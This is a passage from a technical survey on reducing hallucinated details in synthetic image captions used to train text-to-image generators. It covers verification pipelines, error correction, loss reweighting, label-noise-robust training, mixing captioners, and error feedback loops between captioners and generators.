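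The researchers also tried removing $f(I)$ from the formula, so that the captioner moved only away from the drawing. LLaVA-1.5's captions then grew longer, but their coverage fell to 76.6% because many were repetitive or described a single object. Adding the original photograph back recovered most of the lost coverage.

Recaptioning a dataset this way would require generating a new picture and writing a second caption for every image. For a billion images, that could take far more compute than training a better captioner once.

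## Checking and filtering captions after they are written

Training reduces a captioner's errors but doesn't eliminate them, so some developers also check the finished captions against the images, then delete, correct or reject text that appears to be false.

### A verification pass, step by step

*Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) introduces CapMAS, a verification pipeline that uses existing models without further training. *A Glance Is All You Need* (Jain, Barkur and colleagues, 2026) compares CapMAS with its own method, which needs less compute, and includes the prompts for every stage.

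In their version, a vision-language model first writes five captions for the image in response to five similar requests. A language model merges these into one description and splits it into separate claims. The prompt's example splits "He is tall, thin, and pale" into three sentences. The vision-language model then receives the image with one claim at a time, preceded by "True or False?" Finally, the language model receives the merged caption with separate lists of facts and non-facts, and rewrites the caption without the non-facts.

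To sort the claims, the program looks at the probabilities the vision-language model gives to "True" and "False" as the first token of its answer. It computes

$$h=-\log\big(\max(p_{\text{true}}-p_{\text{false}},\,\epsilon)\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number that keeps the logarithm defined when "False" is at least as likely as "True". If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.03, $h$ is 0.08. If they are 0.55 and 0.40, $h$ is 1.90. The program keeps claims that score below a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.69, for example, keeps a claim only if "True" leads by more than 0.5. (The original CapMAS paper prints "min" instead of "max", apparently by mistake, since every claim the model believed would then get the same score.)

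A lower threshold removes more false claims but also more true ones. Lee and colleagues chose theirs using only five example images.

Merging five captions can make checking harder. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, roughly half to two-thirds of hallucinated objects appeared in only one of five captions. A merged caption that includes every detail would contain all of these objects.

Jain and colleagues tested the pipeline on 400 images with long human descriptions, using GPT-4o to judge each claim. In single captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 78.8% of claims were true, compared with 84.7% in the pipeline's output. Either kind of caption was enough to answer 60% of a set of questions about the images. Elsewhere in the paper, however, a checked caption averages 29.3 claims, of which 7.0 are false. That is an error rate of 24%, compared with about 15% in the 400-image test. The researchers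 don't explain the difference.

Some of the remaining errors are guesses that can't be confirmed or ruled out from the image. For a photograph of a bench above a sea of clouds, the checked caption still described the place as probably a popular spot for hiking or watching nature.

### What a checker leaves behind

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 claims, of which 150 are false. A checker flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. Deleting every flagged claim removes 120 false claims and 85 true ones. Of the 795 claims that remain, 30 are false, so the error rate falls from 15% to 3.8%.

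In general, if a checker flags a share $s$ of false claims and a share $f$ of true ones, the error rate changes from $e$ to $e'$ according to

$$\frac{e'}{1-e'}=\frac{e}{1-e}\cdot\frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

The table compares this hypothetical checker with two others whose error rates come from published tests. Lee and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT whether objects from its own captions were in the photo. Catching 95% of the absent objects meant also rejecting 71.7% of the real ones. The other rates come from an earlier study cited by Jain and colleagues, in which language models acting as judges accepted about 96% of valid outputs but flagged fewer than 25% of invalid ones. That study wasn't about captions, so the last row only illustrates how a checker that accepts too many captions would perform.

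| Checker | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | True claims lost | False claims left | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 10% | 85 | 30 of 795 | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, set to catch nearly everything | 95% | 71.7% | 609 | 8 of 248 | 3.0% |
| Agreeable judge | 25% | 4% | 34 | 113 of 929 | 12.1% |

The strict setting hardly improves on the invented checker's error rate, but it discards seven times as many true claims.

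A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate for rare words. In the earlier example of a rare object, 74% of the captions that mentioned it were false. The checker that reduces the overall error rate to 3.8% would still leave 38% of the word's mentions false. To protect rare words, a developer would need a stricter check for them or a reliable outside source for names.

### Which details disappear

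A checking model can't confirm details it can't detect in the image. Lee and colleagues showed this by using three weaker models to check captions written by GPT-4V. They measured what share of the captions' claims were true and what share of detailed questions about the image another model could answer from the caption alone.

| Checker for GPT-4V's captions | True claims | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
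| None | 77.1% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 83.3% | 50.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 85.3% | 48.4% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 82.1% | 53.5% |

Checking with LLaVA-NeXT-13B produced the most accurate captions, but they could be used to answer about a tenth fewer questions than the originals. The researchers say this is because the model rejected many things that GPT-4V had correctly recognised. InternVL-Chat-V1.5, the strongest of the three checkers, improved accuracy without this loss.

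Checkers are probably most likely to remove correct details that involve small objects, dense text or little-known names, because these are hard to verify. Such details are also a large part of what developers hope to gain from a better captioner. If a checker recognises common birds but not rare ones, it will remove correct names mainly from the species that already have the fewest examples.

### Deleting a claim or rejecting the caption

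Many production filters reject the whole image-caption pair, which is simpler than rewriting the caption, but they often check for problems other than hallucination. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes filters for overly long captions and for refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot provide a caption for this image." *BlendFusion* (2026) describes an optional filter that discards pairs with a low CLIP score.

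A CLIP threshold is unlikely to catch a false detail. When Lee and colleagues added errors to accurate human descriptions, the average score fell from 81.3 to 81.0 for invented objects and to 80.9 for wrong attributes, but rose to 81.4 for wrong relations.

Claim-level checks could also be used to reject whole captions. Whether this works better than deleting individual claims depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the 1,000 claims come from 100 captions with ten claims each, and the checker again flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. In the "random" rows below, each claim independently has a 15% chance of being false. In the "clustered" rows, 30 captions contain five false claims each and the other 70 contain none.

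| Rule | False claims | Captions kept | Claims kept | False claims kept | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete flagged claims | random or clustered | 100 | 795 | 30 | 3.8% |
| Reject captions with any flag | random | 10 | 101 | 4 | 3.8% |
| Reject captions with any flag | clustered | 24 | 244 | almost none | under 0.1% |
| Reject captions with three or more flags | random | 66 | 663 | 72 | 10.9% |
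| Reject captions with three or more flags | clustered | 66 | 662 | 5 | 0.8% |

If errors are random, rejecting every flagged caption discards 90% of the images and lowers the error rate no more than deletion does. If errors are clustered, rejection removes almost all of them but also discards about two-thirds of the entirely correct captions. Accepting captions with up to two flags saves most of those correct captions.

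Real captions probably fall between these extremes. Tencent's audit suggests that errors in Recap-DataComp-1B are moderately clustered. A developer could delete isolated flagged claims, and reject captions with many flagged claims or send their images to a better captioner.

Rejection also changes which images the generator trains on, because long captions and captions of complicated images are more likely to fail. Deleting only the part of the caption that failed keeps the image but leaves its caption less complete.

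### HunyuanImage 3.0's production check

*HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* gives a rare published example of caption verification in the training of a large commercial generator. The captioner receives the image along with the findings of two tools, one for text and one for named entities. A "bidirectional verification loop" then compares the finished caption with these findings, and Tencent's team keeps only the samples where they agree.

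Checking the caption against the tools' output should catch invented names and misread text, and checking the output against the caption should catch names and text that the caption leaves out. Neither check would catch a wrong colour, count or position, or an ordinary object that isn't in the image.

Tencent's team doesn't disclose how closely the caption and the findings must match, how many samples fail, or how often the captions were wrong before and after the check. They also don't compare generators trained with and without the check. The report says nearly 5 billion images remained after image filtering, but not how many passed verification. *Symbiotic-MoE* (2026) describes a later model that builds on a Hunyuan vision-language model and uses the same kind of loop, but it doesn't give pass or error rates either.

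The captioner receives the tools' findings before it writes, which could weaken the check. If the text reader misreads "internode" as "intermodal", the captioner may copy the mistake, and the caption will then agree with the tool. A second text reader whose output isn't given to the captioner would provide a more independent check.

The loop may also discard text-heavy images more often than others. If every piece of text has to match and each has a 98% chance of doing so, a sign with two pieces of text would pass 96% of the time, but a poster with 20 would pass only 67%. Tencent doesn't report whether its rule is this strict.

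### Correcting only the wrong words

Sometimes correcting a wrong word is better than deleting the claim that contains it. If a caption calls a vase a bowl, deleting the claim leaves the vase out of the caption, but replacing "bowl" with "vase" gives the generator the correct label.

*ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this kind of correction. A detector model lists the wrong words and classifies each error as one of six types: object, attribute, number, text, relation or fact (meaning a named entity). An ordinary program then marks those words in the caption, and a reviewer model checks each marked passage and suggests a replacement.

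The program copies the rest of the caption exactly. When GPT-4o did the whole job by itself, it sometimes changed correct text, for example by shortening "ticket vending machine" to "ticket machine". A model that rewrites a whole caption can introduce new errors in the same way.

To train the system, the researchers collected 6,854 captions from 12 models, and 211 annotators marked the errors. The researchers also generated 20,000 artificial examples in which one error could lead to others. For instance, if a caption mentions apples that aren't in the image, it may also describe their position on a table. A system that corrected the mention of apples but not their position would still produce a false caption.

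ZINA reached a detection $F_1$ of 45.2 on 400 test captions, compared with 29.4 for GPT-4o. Wada and colleagues acknowledge that ZINA often misses hallucinations and is fairly slow.

For recaptioning, a bigger obstacle is that ZINA also receives a detailed human description of each image. Developers who had such descriptions for their web images wouldn't need synthetic captions. The description seems to have mattered more than the image in the tests of GPT-4o, whose score fell only from 29.4 to 27.0 without the image. ZINA's score therefore doesn't show how well it would correct captions of images that have no human description.

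### When checking adds hallucinations

CapMAS checks each claim separately. Some other methods show a model the image and the full caption together, ask it what is wrong, and use the answer to revise the caption. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this can make captions worse, because the false claims in the caption influence how the model interprets the image.

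In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B described COCO photographs and then revised its captions using different kinds of feedback. BERTScore measures how similar a caption is to reference text, and higher is better.

| Feedback used for revision | Captions with an absent object | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| None (original caption) | 7.0% | 0.588 |
| Written from the image and caption together | 8.0% | 0.528 |
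| Based on facts extracted separately from each | about 7% | 0.603 |
| Separate facts, with the riskiest claims selected | 5.0% | 0.643 |

The increase from 7% to 8% is small, since the original captions' rate varied by about 0.8 points between runs. Joint feedback also doesn't always raise the rate. Volcano, an existing joint-feedback method, left Qwen's rate at 7.0% and reduced LLaVA-1.5's from 6.0% to 4.0%.

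To study the cause, Zhao and colleagues selected 1,000 photographs of scenes such as beaches and kitchens, each missing an object that people often mention there. Joint feedback mentioned the missing object in 5.0% of cases, compared with 2.0% for the method in the last row of the table. This fits their explanation, but the count doesn't separate feedback that treats the object as present from feedback that points out its absence.

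Their proposed remedy, TIGER, keeps the image and the caption apart while it gathers evidence. Before any caption exists, the model lists visible facts as short triples, such as "person, holds, rope". Later, it extracts claims from the caption in the same form without looking at the image. A program compares the two lists and gives each claim $f$ a risk score:

$$r(f)=(1-s(f))+\lambda\,c(f)$$

Here $s(f)$ measures how well the image facts support the claim, $c(f)$ measures how strongly they contradict it, and $\lambda$ weights the contradictions. If the list of image facts includes two trucks and the caption mentions three, the claim gets a high conflict score. The model then revises the riskiest claims, and the process repeats for up to five rounds.

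Separating the lists prevents the caption from influencing the image list, but the same model still produces both. If it mistakes a dark rectangle for a phone each time, the phone will appear in both lists and look well supported. Because the image list may be incomplete, the scoring method also lets claims about the same object share support, so an invented hat on a real dog could gain support from correct claims about the dog.

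### Checking a caption by drawing it

Another way to check a caption is to generate an image from it and compare that image with the original photograph. *Exploiting Semantic Reconstruction to Mitigate Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces ESREAL, a method that uses this comparison as a training signal for captioners. Developers could also use the comparison to filter captions.

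The generator SDXL Turbo draws four pictures for each caption, because a single one may be unrepresentative. An object detector then searches both the generated pictures and the photograph for each object in the caption. If it finds an object only in the generated pictures, the captioner receives a penalty of −1 for that word. In one example, the method penalises LLaVA for describing an elderly man on a porch as holding a tennis racket, which is not in the photograph.

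For attributes, CLIP compares the matching regions of the two pictures. If their similarity is $\text{sim}$, the penalty is $(\text{sim}-1)/2$, which is near zero when the regions look alike. For spatial relations, the method compares the direction from one object to another in each picture.

Kim and colleagues tested the penalties on pairs of captions, one written by a person and the other with errors that GPT-4 had added. The caption with errors received the larger penalty in 78% of pairs. Training LLaVA with the method reduced the share of its captions that mentioned an absent object from 64% to 43%, but coverage of real objects also fell, from 45% to 42%.

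The paper acknowledges that mistakes by the generator, the object detector or CLIP can affect the result. A mistake especially relevant to recaptioning occurs when the generator has learned from bad captions, for example to draw vases when asked for bowls. If a captioner then describes a photograph of a vase as showing a bowl, the generator draws a vase, which matches the photograph, so the comparison reveals no error. The object detector also misses the error if it identifies both vases as the same kind of object, because the penalty applies only when it finds the object in the generated image but not in the photograph.

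The method can also miss an invented object, such as a lamp, if the generator ignores the word for it, because the drawing then contains no lamp to penalise. These failures follow from how the method works, but the 78% result doesn't measure how common they are, because the test used errors that GPT-4 had added rather than errors that the generator had learned.

A developer could reduce the risk by using a generator trained on different captions, but that wouldn't help with mistakes that both sets of captions share.

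### Avoiding the extra passes

These checks are slow because they require several model calls for each image. Jain and colleagues measured 115 seconds per image for the CapMAS pipeline on an A100 GPU, compared with 8.7 seconds for one ordinary caption. At that speed, a single GPU would need about 3,650 years to check a billion images. Processing many images at once would reduce this considerably, but checking would still take far more computation than captioning. In a separate test, TIGER took 199 seconds per image, or 123 with a rule that stopped it when further rounds no longer helped.

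Jain and colleagues avoid the extra calls by training the captioner with a method called SimLoss, which uses images without captions. A frozen embedding model turns each image into a vector. The captioner processes the same image, and a small added network turns its internal state into a second vector. For a batch of $N$ images, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{(s_{ij}-s_{ii})/\tau}\Big)$$

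where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the frozen vector for image $i$ and the captioner's vector for image $j$, and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low when each image matches the captioner's representation of that image much better than its representations of the others. The captioner therefore has a reason to retain details that distinguish similar images. After training, developers remove the embedding model and the added network, and the captioner writes in a single pass.

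| Method | True claims | Questions answered | Words per caption | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original captioner | 78.8% | 60.0% | 348 | 8.7 |
| CapMAS pipeline | 84.7% | 60.0% | 190 | 115.3 |
| SimLoss | 84.9% | 59.9% | 115 | 5.8 |

SimLoss was as accurate as the pipeline and took about a twentieth of the time. Part of the saving comes from its shorter captions. An output limit may have contributed, since five of the ten SimLoss captions printed in the paper end mid-sentence. Cutting off a caption can also remove the speculative remarks that often come at the end. Length probably doesn't fully explain the higher accuracy, because other trained captioners in the comparison wrote 164 to 182 words and only 79% to 80% of their claims were true.

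The SimLoss objective doesn't check whether each statement in a caption is true. The trained captioner described the antlers and body of a driftwood moose sculpture in detail but called it a deer, a mistake that more cautious captioners avoided. Jain and colleagues suggest adding a lightweight factual check, which would bring back some of the computation.

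## Training generators on captions that still contain errors

Even after checking, a large dataset will contain some false captions, so researchers have also tried to change how the generator learns from them. One method gives suspect words less influence, another corrects the training loss for wrong labels, and many developers mix captions from several sources. Researchers have tested only the first method on captioning models' hallucinations. They tested the loss correction on wrong class labels and judged caption mixtures by general image quality and prompt following.

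### Whether training evens out the differences

These methods matter only if a generator learns different things from different captions of an image, and the experiment by Yu and colleagues described earlier suggests that it does. They fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on different captions, using the same random seed, and the copies' noise predictions diverged and then stayed apart. The pattern was the same whether they measured the gap as a sum of absolute differences, as a straight-line distance or as the largest single difference. Each point on their curves averages about 4,000 samples.

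The researchers take this as a sign that caption noise needs attention, but the captions also differed in length and style. A control pair of generators trained on accurate paraphrases would show how much of the gap comes from errors.

### Scoring each word with and without the image

To find suspect words, Yu and colleagues use something that developers normally throw away, the probability a captioner gives to each token. They run LLaVA over a finished caption and record two probabilities for each token $c_k$:

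$$s^i_k=P(c_k\mid I,\,c_{<k}),\qquad s^t_k=P(c_k\mid c_{<k})$$

where $I$ is the image and $c_{<k}$ the text before the token. The first probability uses the image and the second doesn't, so the difference between them shows how much the image supports the word.

In an invented example, a caption mentions "broccoli and a fork", and "fork" has a probability of 0.6 based on the text alone. A photograph with a fork might raise that to 0.95, and one without a fork might lower it to 0.3. The preprint's formula subtracts the with-image score from the text-only score, so a positive difference makes the word suspect. The caption of the preprint's histogram describes the opposite subtraction.

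The researchers had GPT-4o (or the smaller GPT-4o-mini, according to their supplement) mark the false words in 1,000 captions, then compared the marked tokens' scores with those of all tokens. They describe the difference as "subtle but distinct", with substantial overlap among low scores. They don't report what share of false words a given cut-off would catch, or how many true words it would wrongly flag. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a captioner's probabilities separated real objects from invented ones with a score of only 0.69, where 0.5 is chance, so a word's score is probably a weak signal of whether that word is false.

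Token probabilities can still help choose between whole captions. *Simple Token Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness* (Petryk, 2024) combined them into a score for each candidate caption. A separate version that learned to estimate confidence from training data reduced object hallucination on COCO by a relative 30%.

### Turning down suspect words

Yu and colleagues leave the caption as it is and change how much attention the generator pays to each token. LLaVA and Stable Diffusion divide text into tokens differently, so the program first matches tokens that cover the same characters, averaging the scores where several LLaVA tokens correspond to one of the generator's. In the cross-attention layers, it then multiplies the attention given to token $k$ by

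$$w_k=\begin{cases}-\text{softmax}(s^t_k) & \text{if } s^t_k>\epsilon\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a cut-off and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Over a caption of 77 tokens, each share would lie between about 0.005 and 0.035. The minus sign may be a misprint, but it hardly matters, because the weight is close to zero either way. The method nearly switches off attention to suspect words.

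A more serious problem is that the equation uses the text-only score, which is the same for "fork" after "broccoli and a" whether or not the photograph shows a fork. The score identifies words that are easy to guess from the text, including many hallucinations but also true details and grammatical words like "of". Reweighting could therefore help partly by making the generator rely on more informative words, true or false. Training on corrected captions with and without reweighting would separate the two effects, but the researchers report no such test.

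Their best cut-off also seems too low for a hallucination filter. They set it at the 30th percentile of each batch's scores, so the program would turn down about 70% of tokens, according to the equation. Yet they aim for a cut-off that rarely catches true words, and they note that hallucinations make up only a small part of most captions.

Deleting the suspect tokens and joining up what was left worked worse than reweighting them. Deletion leaves a broken sentence, whereas reweighting lets the text encoder read the whole caption. With reweighting, however, a false word can still influence the generator through the words that follow it, because each token's vector can carry information from earlier words.

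### What the reweighting achieved

To test the method, Yu and colleagues built InstructBench, which has 200 prompts for each of four kinds of detail that captioners often get wrong. GPT-4o answers a yes-or-no question about each generated image, such as whether a cat's eyes are open. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for each kind of detail. The last column shows how often a simple classifier recognised objects from the generator's internal features.

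| Training captions | CLIP score | FID | Position | Colour | Count | Features | Average | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 25.46 | 26.38 | 27% | 43% | 19% | 57% | 36.5% | 82.2% |
| Share-Captioner | 26.03 | 27.13 | 31% | 53% | 21% | 61% | 41.5% | 89.5% |
| Share-Captioner, reweighted | 26.57 | 24.63 | 33% | 55% | 20% | 64% | 43.0% | 94.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 25.94 | 27.25 | 30% | 44% | 21% | 60% | 38.8% | 85.0% |
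| LLaVA-v1.6, reweighted | 26.48 | 31.50 | 27% | 56% | 12% | 66% | 40.3% | 92.5% |

With Share-Captioner's captions, everything except counting improved slightly. With LLaVA's captions, colour improved by 12 points, but counting fell by 9, and FID worsened from 27.25 to 31.50, the worst FID in the table.

The average rose by 1.5 points for both captioners. If the researchers generated one image per prompt, each average has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain the gain. The changes in LLaVA's colour and count scores are less likely to be due to chance.

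Results in the supplement to the version published in 2026 are still weaker for counts than for colour and position. Yu and colleagues suggest that number words were too rare in training. In a sample of 10,000 captions, "five" appeared 89 times and "red" 11,147 times. This rarity could explain low count scores in general, but not the drop from 21% to 12%, because both copies were trained on the same LLaVA captions.

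These figures come from the December 2024 preprint, which was labelled as work in progress and still had "XXX" in place of the number of captions and "XX" in place of a third captioner's name. It also prints one result under two captioners, because the numbers in the reweighted Share-Captioner row appear again in a comparison of cut-offs that supposedly used only LLaVA's captions.

| Cut-off percentile | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
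|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBench average | 33.3% | 43.0% | 40.0% | 37.3% | 34.5% |
| FID | 28.83 | 24.63 | 31.25 | 28.38 | 30.75 |

Three of the five cut-offs did worse on InstructBench than no reweighting if these runs used LLaVA's captions, and four did if they used Share-Captioner's. With the cut-off at the 90th percentile, the method should change only a tenth of the tokens, but the average score was lower than that of either unweighted copy. Either the method is very sensitive to its cut-off, or its effect is hard to distinguish from variation between training runs.

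### Correcting the loss for wrong labels

Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, take a more principled approach for images with a single class label. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. The images labelled $\tilde{y}$ are then a mixture of the true classes $y$:

$$p(x\mid\tilde{y})=\sum_y P(y\mid\tilde{y})\,p(x\mid y)$$

Ordinary training teaches the generator this mixture. If 20% of the images labelled "dog" show cats, it will draw cats for a fifth of "dog" requests. To avoid this, the researchers have the generator predict the noise for every possible true class, and compare the weighted sum with the actual noise. In terms of noise prediction, the loss is

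$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big\lVert \epsilon-\sum_y w_y\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y)\Big\rVert_2^2\right],\qquad w_y=P(y\mid\tilde{y},\,z_t)$$

where $w_y$ is the probability that $y$ is the true class, given the label and the noisy image $z_t$. When noise hides almost everything, the weights for an image labelled "dog" are about 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat. Once a cat is clearly visible, the weight for dog falls to nearly zero, and the image stops teaching the generator what "dog" means. The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, the best network for this loss learns the true classes. Users can then request "dog" without any weighting.

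Estimating the weights requires a table of how often each true class receives each label, and a classifier trained on the same faulty labels. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and 20% of the pictures of each carry the other's label. For a clear picture of a cat, a well-trained classifier gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%, matching how often such pictures carry each label. Correcting for the 20% error rate raises the chance of a cat to 100%. If the error rates are unknown, they can be estimated from the faulty data.

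The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They changed each label with a probability of 40%, either to a random class or to a similar one. The table gives FID (lower is better) for all images together and averaged over the classes. It also gives the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained only on generated ones.

| Labels | Training loss | FID, all images | FID by class | Classifier accuracy |
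|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 1.92 | 10.23 | 77.7% |
| Random errors | ordinary | 2.07 | 30.45 | 47.2% |
| Random errors | corrected | 2.43 | 15.92 | 62.3% |
| Similar-class errors | ordinary | 2.23 | 15.18 | 69.0% |
| Similar-class errors | corrected | 2.06 | 12.54 | 71.5% |

Random errors tripled the FID computed within each class but barely changed the ordinary FID, because the generator's pictures were still realistic but didn't match their labels.

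Random errors also did more harm than similar-class errors, which seems to contradict the argument that systematic errors are worse. But the main tests didn't use guidance, which in the earlier calculations corrects random errors and amplifies systematic ones. Similar-class tests also often leave some classes unchanged, so these may have had fewer wrong labels.

The improvement was smaller with real labelling errors. Clothing-1M contains a million web images in 14 clothing classes, and only about 62% of the labels are correct. The corrected loss lowered FID from 6.67 to 4.94, but classifier accuracy rose only from 46.5% to 47.8%.

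Repairing the labels before training can work much better than correcting the loss. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the corrected loss raised accuracy from 15.4% to 21.2% when 40% of labels were randomly wrong. When Na and colleagues first repaired the labels with another method, DISC, ordinary training reached 42.2%, and the corrected loss added only 0.2 points. This suggests that developers with the resources to check captions reliably should do that first.

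### Why captions are harder than class labels

A table of label errors for ten classes has 100 entries. One for 10,000 nouns would have 100 million, and most of those errors would occur too rarely for their rates to be estimated. Error rates for whole captions would be even harder to estimate, since almost every caption is unique.

A caption with an error is usually right about most things, so correcting it may mean changing only one colour, whereas a wrong class label has to be replaced entirely. Invented objects also don't fit the idea of confusion between classes, because a caption that adds a frisbee to a scene hasn't substituted it for another object.

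The assumption about errors also fails, because a captioner's mistakes depend on the particular image and on what it has already written. For example, it may take a dark rectangle for a phone or add a laptop to a picture of a cat. Some errors can't be corrected at all. If a captioner gives ten similar birds one of ten names at random, every row of the table is the same, and the names contain no information about which bird is which. Guidance fails here for the same reason.

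A developer could adapt the method to one doubtful claim at a time. The generator would predict the noise twice, once with the full caption $c$ and once with a version $c'$ that leaves out the claim, and the loss would use

$$q\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)+(1-q)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c')$$

where $q$ is the probability that the claim is true, given the noisy image. This would need an extra prediction for each doubtful claim and a trustworthy estimate of $q$, and it is only a sketch of how the idea might carry over.

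### Drawing captions from several models

Mixing captions is easier, and developers do it mainly for variety. Aubin and colleagues chose four captioners for MONET after comparing candidates on 100 images, because relying on one can make a generator worse at unfamiliar prompts. Tao (2026) reports in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* that captioners' styles are distinct enough for a classifier to tell which model wrote a caption with 99.7% accuracy. When the classifier saw only an image generated from the caption, it was right at most half the time.

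Aubin and colleagues first trained their own generator on equal shares of captions from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and InternVL3-8B, then gradually added captions from the other two captioners until all four had equal shares. They tested general prompt following but not hallucination. In their smaller ImageNet experiment, training on a mixture of captioners gave better text alignment but worse FID. The test prompts came equally from the same captioners as the mixture, which favoured the generator trained on all of them.

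Mixing doesn't lower the average error rate if the captioners are equally accurate. For a word $w$ and an image $x$, the chance of a false mention in an equal mixture of captioners A, B and C is

$$\bar{e}_w(x)=\frac{e^A_w(x)+e^B_w(x)+e^C_w(x)}{3}$$

Suppose there are 10,000 photographs of desks. Lamps, mugs and plants each appear in 400 of them, and every captioner mentions these objects whenever they are there. Each captioner also makes 600 false mentions.

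| Captions | False lamps | False mugs | False plants | Total | "Lamp" mentions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One captioner that invents lamps | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 60% |
| Three that invent different objects | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 33% |
| Three that all invent lamps | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 60% |

Mixing captioners that make different errors changes "lamp" from mostly wrong to mostly right, but "mug" and "plant", which were always right with the first captioner alone, are now wrong a third of the time. Without guidance, an ideal generator would draw the requested object in 67% of images for all three words, compared with an average of 80% with the first captioner alone. With guidance at strength 3, all these figures would be above 99%, so mixing captioners would hardly matter for random errors like these.

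Mixing captioners should matter more for names that one captioner consistently confuses. In the earlier example, a captioner used one bird's name for 20% of that bird's pictures and 30% of a lookalike's, and guidance at strength 3 produced the lookalike 77% of the time. Suppose two other captioners also use the name for 20% of the right bird's pictures, but for only 5% of the lookalike's, because they confuse other species instead. In an equal mixture of the three, the lookalike's rate falls to 13.3%. The name is now used 1.5 times as often for the right bird as for the lookalike, and guidance at strength 3 would produce the right bird 77% of the time. If all three captioners confuse the same two birds at the same rates, mixing changes nothing.

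Mixing captioners is harder to justify when their error rates differ. If three captioners had error rates of 3%, 5% and 20%, an equal mixture of their captions would have a rate of 9.3%, about three times that of the best captioner. A developer would prefer the mixture only if they believed the best captioner's few errors were unusually systematic. Mixing also requires a lot of compute, since captioning took about 79% of the 175,000 GPU-hours that went into MONET.

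Taking several captions from one model is less promising, because a captioner repeats many of its mistakes. The i1 generator's developers did this, and Brack and colleagues tried a new caption on each pass, but neither group tested whether its approach reduced hallucination.

Different captioners can also miss the same content. The web text for one photograph in MONET describes a baby nursing while its father and brother look on, but none of the four captioners mentions nursing. They disagree about who is holding the baby. Florence-2-Large names a man and a woman, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite names an older brother. If the web text is right, mixing the four captioners' output would spread the false statements about who is holding the baby across different captions, but the generator would not learn from this image what nursing looks like.

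One way to recover such details is to keep some of the original text, as DALL-E 3's developers did for 5% of captions. In *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, Lai, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2024) found that combining alt text with synthetic captions could work better than using synthetic captions alone. However, they measured alignment and general performance, not whether the generator learned fewer false associations. In Yu and colleagues' data, web text named absent objects about as often as the captioners did. But people wrote most of it for purposes other than describing images, so its errors are less likely to match a captioner's.

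## What happens when captioners and generators train on each other's output

Errors pass from a captioner through a dataset into a generator. They can also re-enter training data, because developers now train some generators on generated images and some captioners on other captioners' text. Whether errors build up over several rounds of training depends on how much of each error carries over to the next round and how much new, accurate data developers add.

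### How an error gets back into the training data

Recaptioning is the most direct way for a mistake to pass from one generator to the next. A developer collects images, some of them made by an older generator, and a captioner describes them to train a new one. If the older generator drew a vase when asked for a bowl, and the captioner also mistakes vases for bowls, the new generator learns the same mistake. If the captioner labels the vase correctly, the mistake isn't passed on.

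Captioners also learn from one another. Tencent's captioner started from drafts by GPT-4o, and the captioner in *ClaimDiff-RL* from captions by Gemini-3-Pro. Others learn from generated images. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) describes an experiment with COCO in which captioning got steadily worse as generated images entered the training data.

Developers also reuse captions as prompts for new training images, and this route can make a false word come true.

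### When a false word comes true

Suppose a captioner adds a lamp to its description of a photograph of a bare desk. The caption is false for that photograph, but a generator prompted with it draws a desk with a lamp, and the new image matches the text. A check of the new image against its caption would find no error, even though the captioner invented the lamp and the dataset now shows lamps on desks too often.

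In the earlier invented example, 400 of 10,000 desk photographs showed a lamp, and the captioner mentioned a lamp in its captions for those 400 and for 600 others. Suppose a developer generates one image from each caption, and the generator draws a lamp for 90% of the captions that mention one and for none of the rest.

| Images | Show a lamp | Captions that mention a lamp | Mentions that are false |
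|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 photographs | 4% | 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 generated images | 9% | 1,000 | 10% |
| Both together | 6.5% | 2,000 | 35% |

A captioner trained on the larger dataset might more often describe lamps that are absent, because lamps are now 1.6 times as common on desks as they were in the photographs. The larger dataset still scores better on the usual measures, since a smaller share of its claims about lamps is false.

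Wrong names don't get corrected this way. If a captioner gives a bird the name of a similar species, the generator draws whatever it has learned to associate with that name. If it has learned the wrong bird, the new image-caption pair is also false.

MONET, the open dataset by Aubin and colleagues, takes this approach. About 13.8 million of its 103.8 million images, or 13%, come from three generators: Z-Image (5.9 million), FLUX.1-schnell (4.4 million) and FLUX.2-klein-4B (3.5 million). The researchers took the prompts from MONET's own model-written captions and an open prompt collection, then expanded them with a language model, Qwen3-4B.

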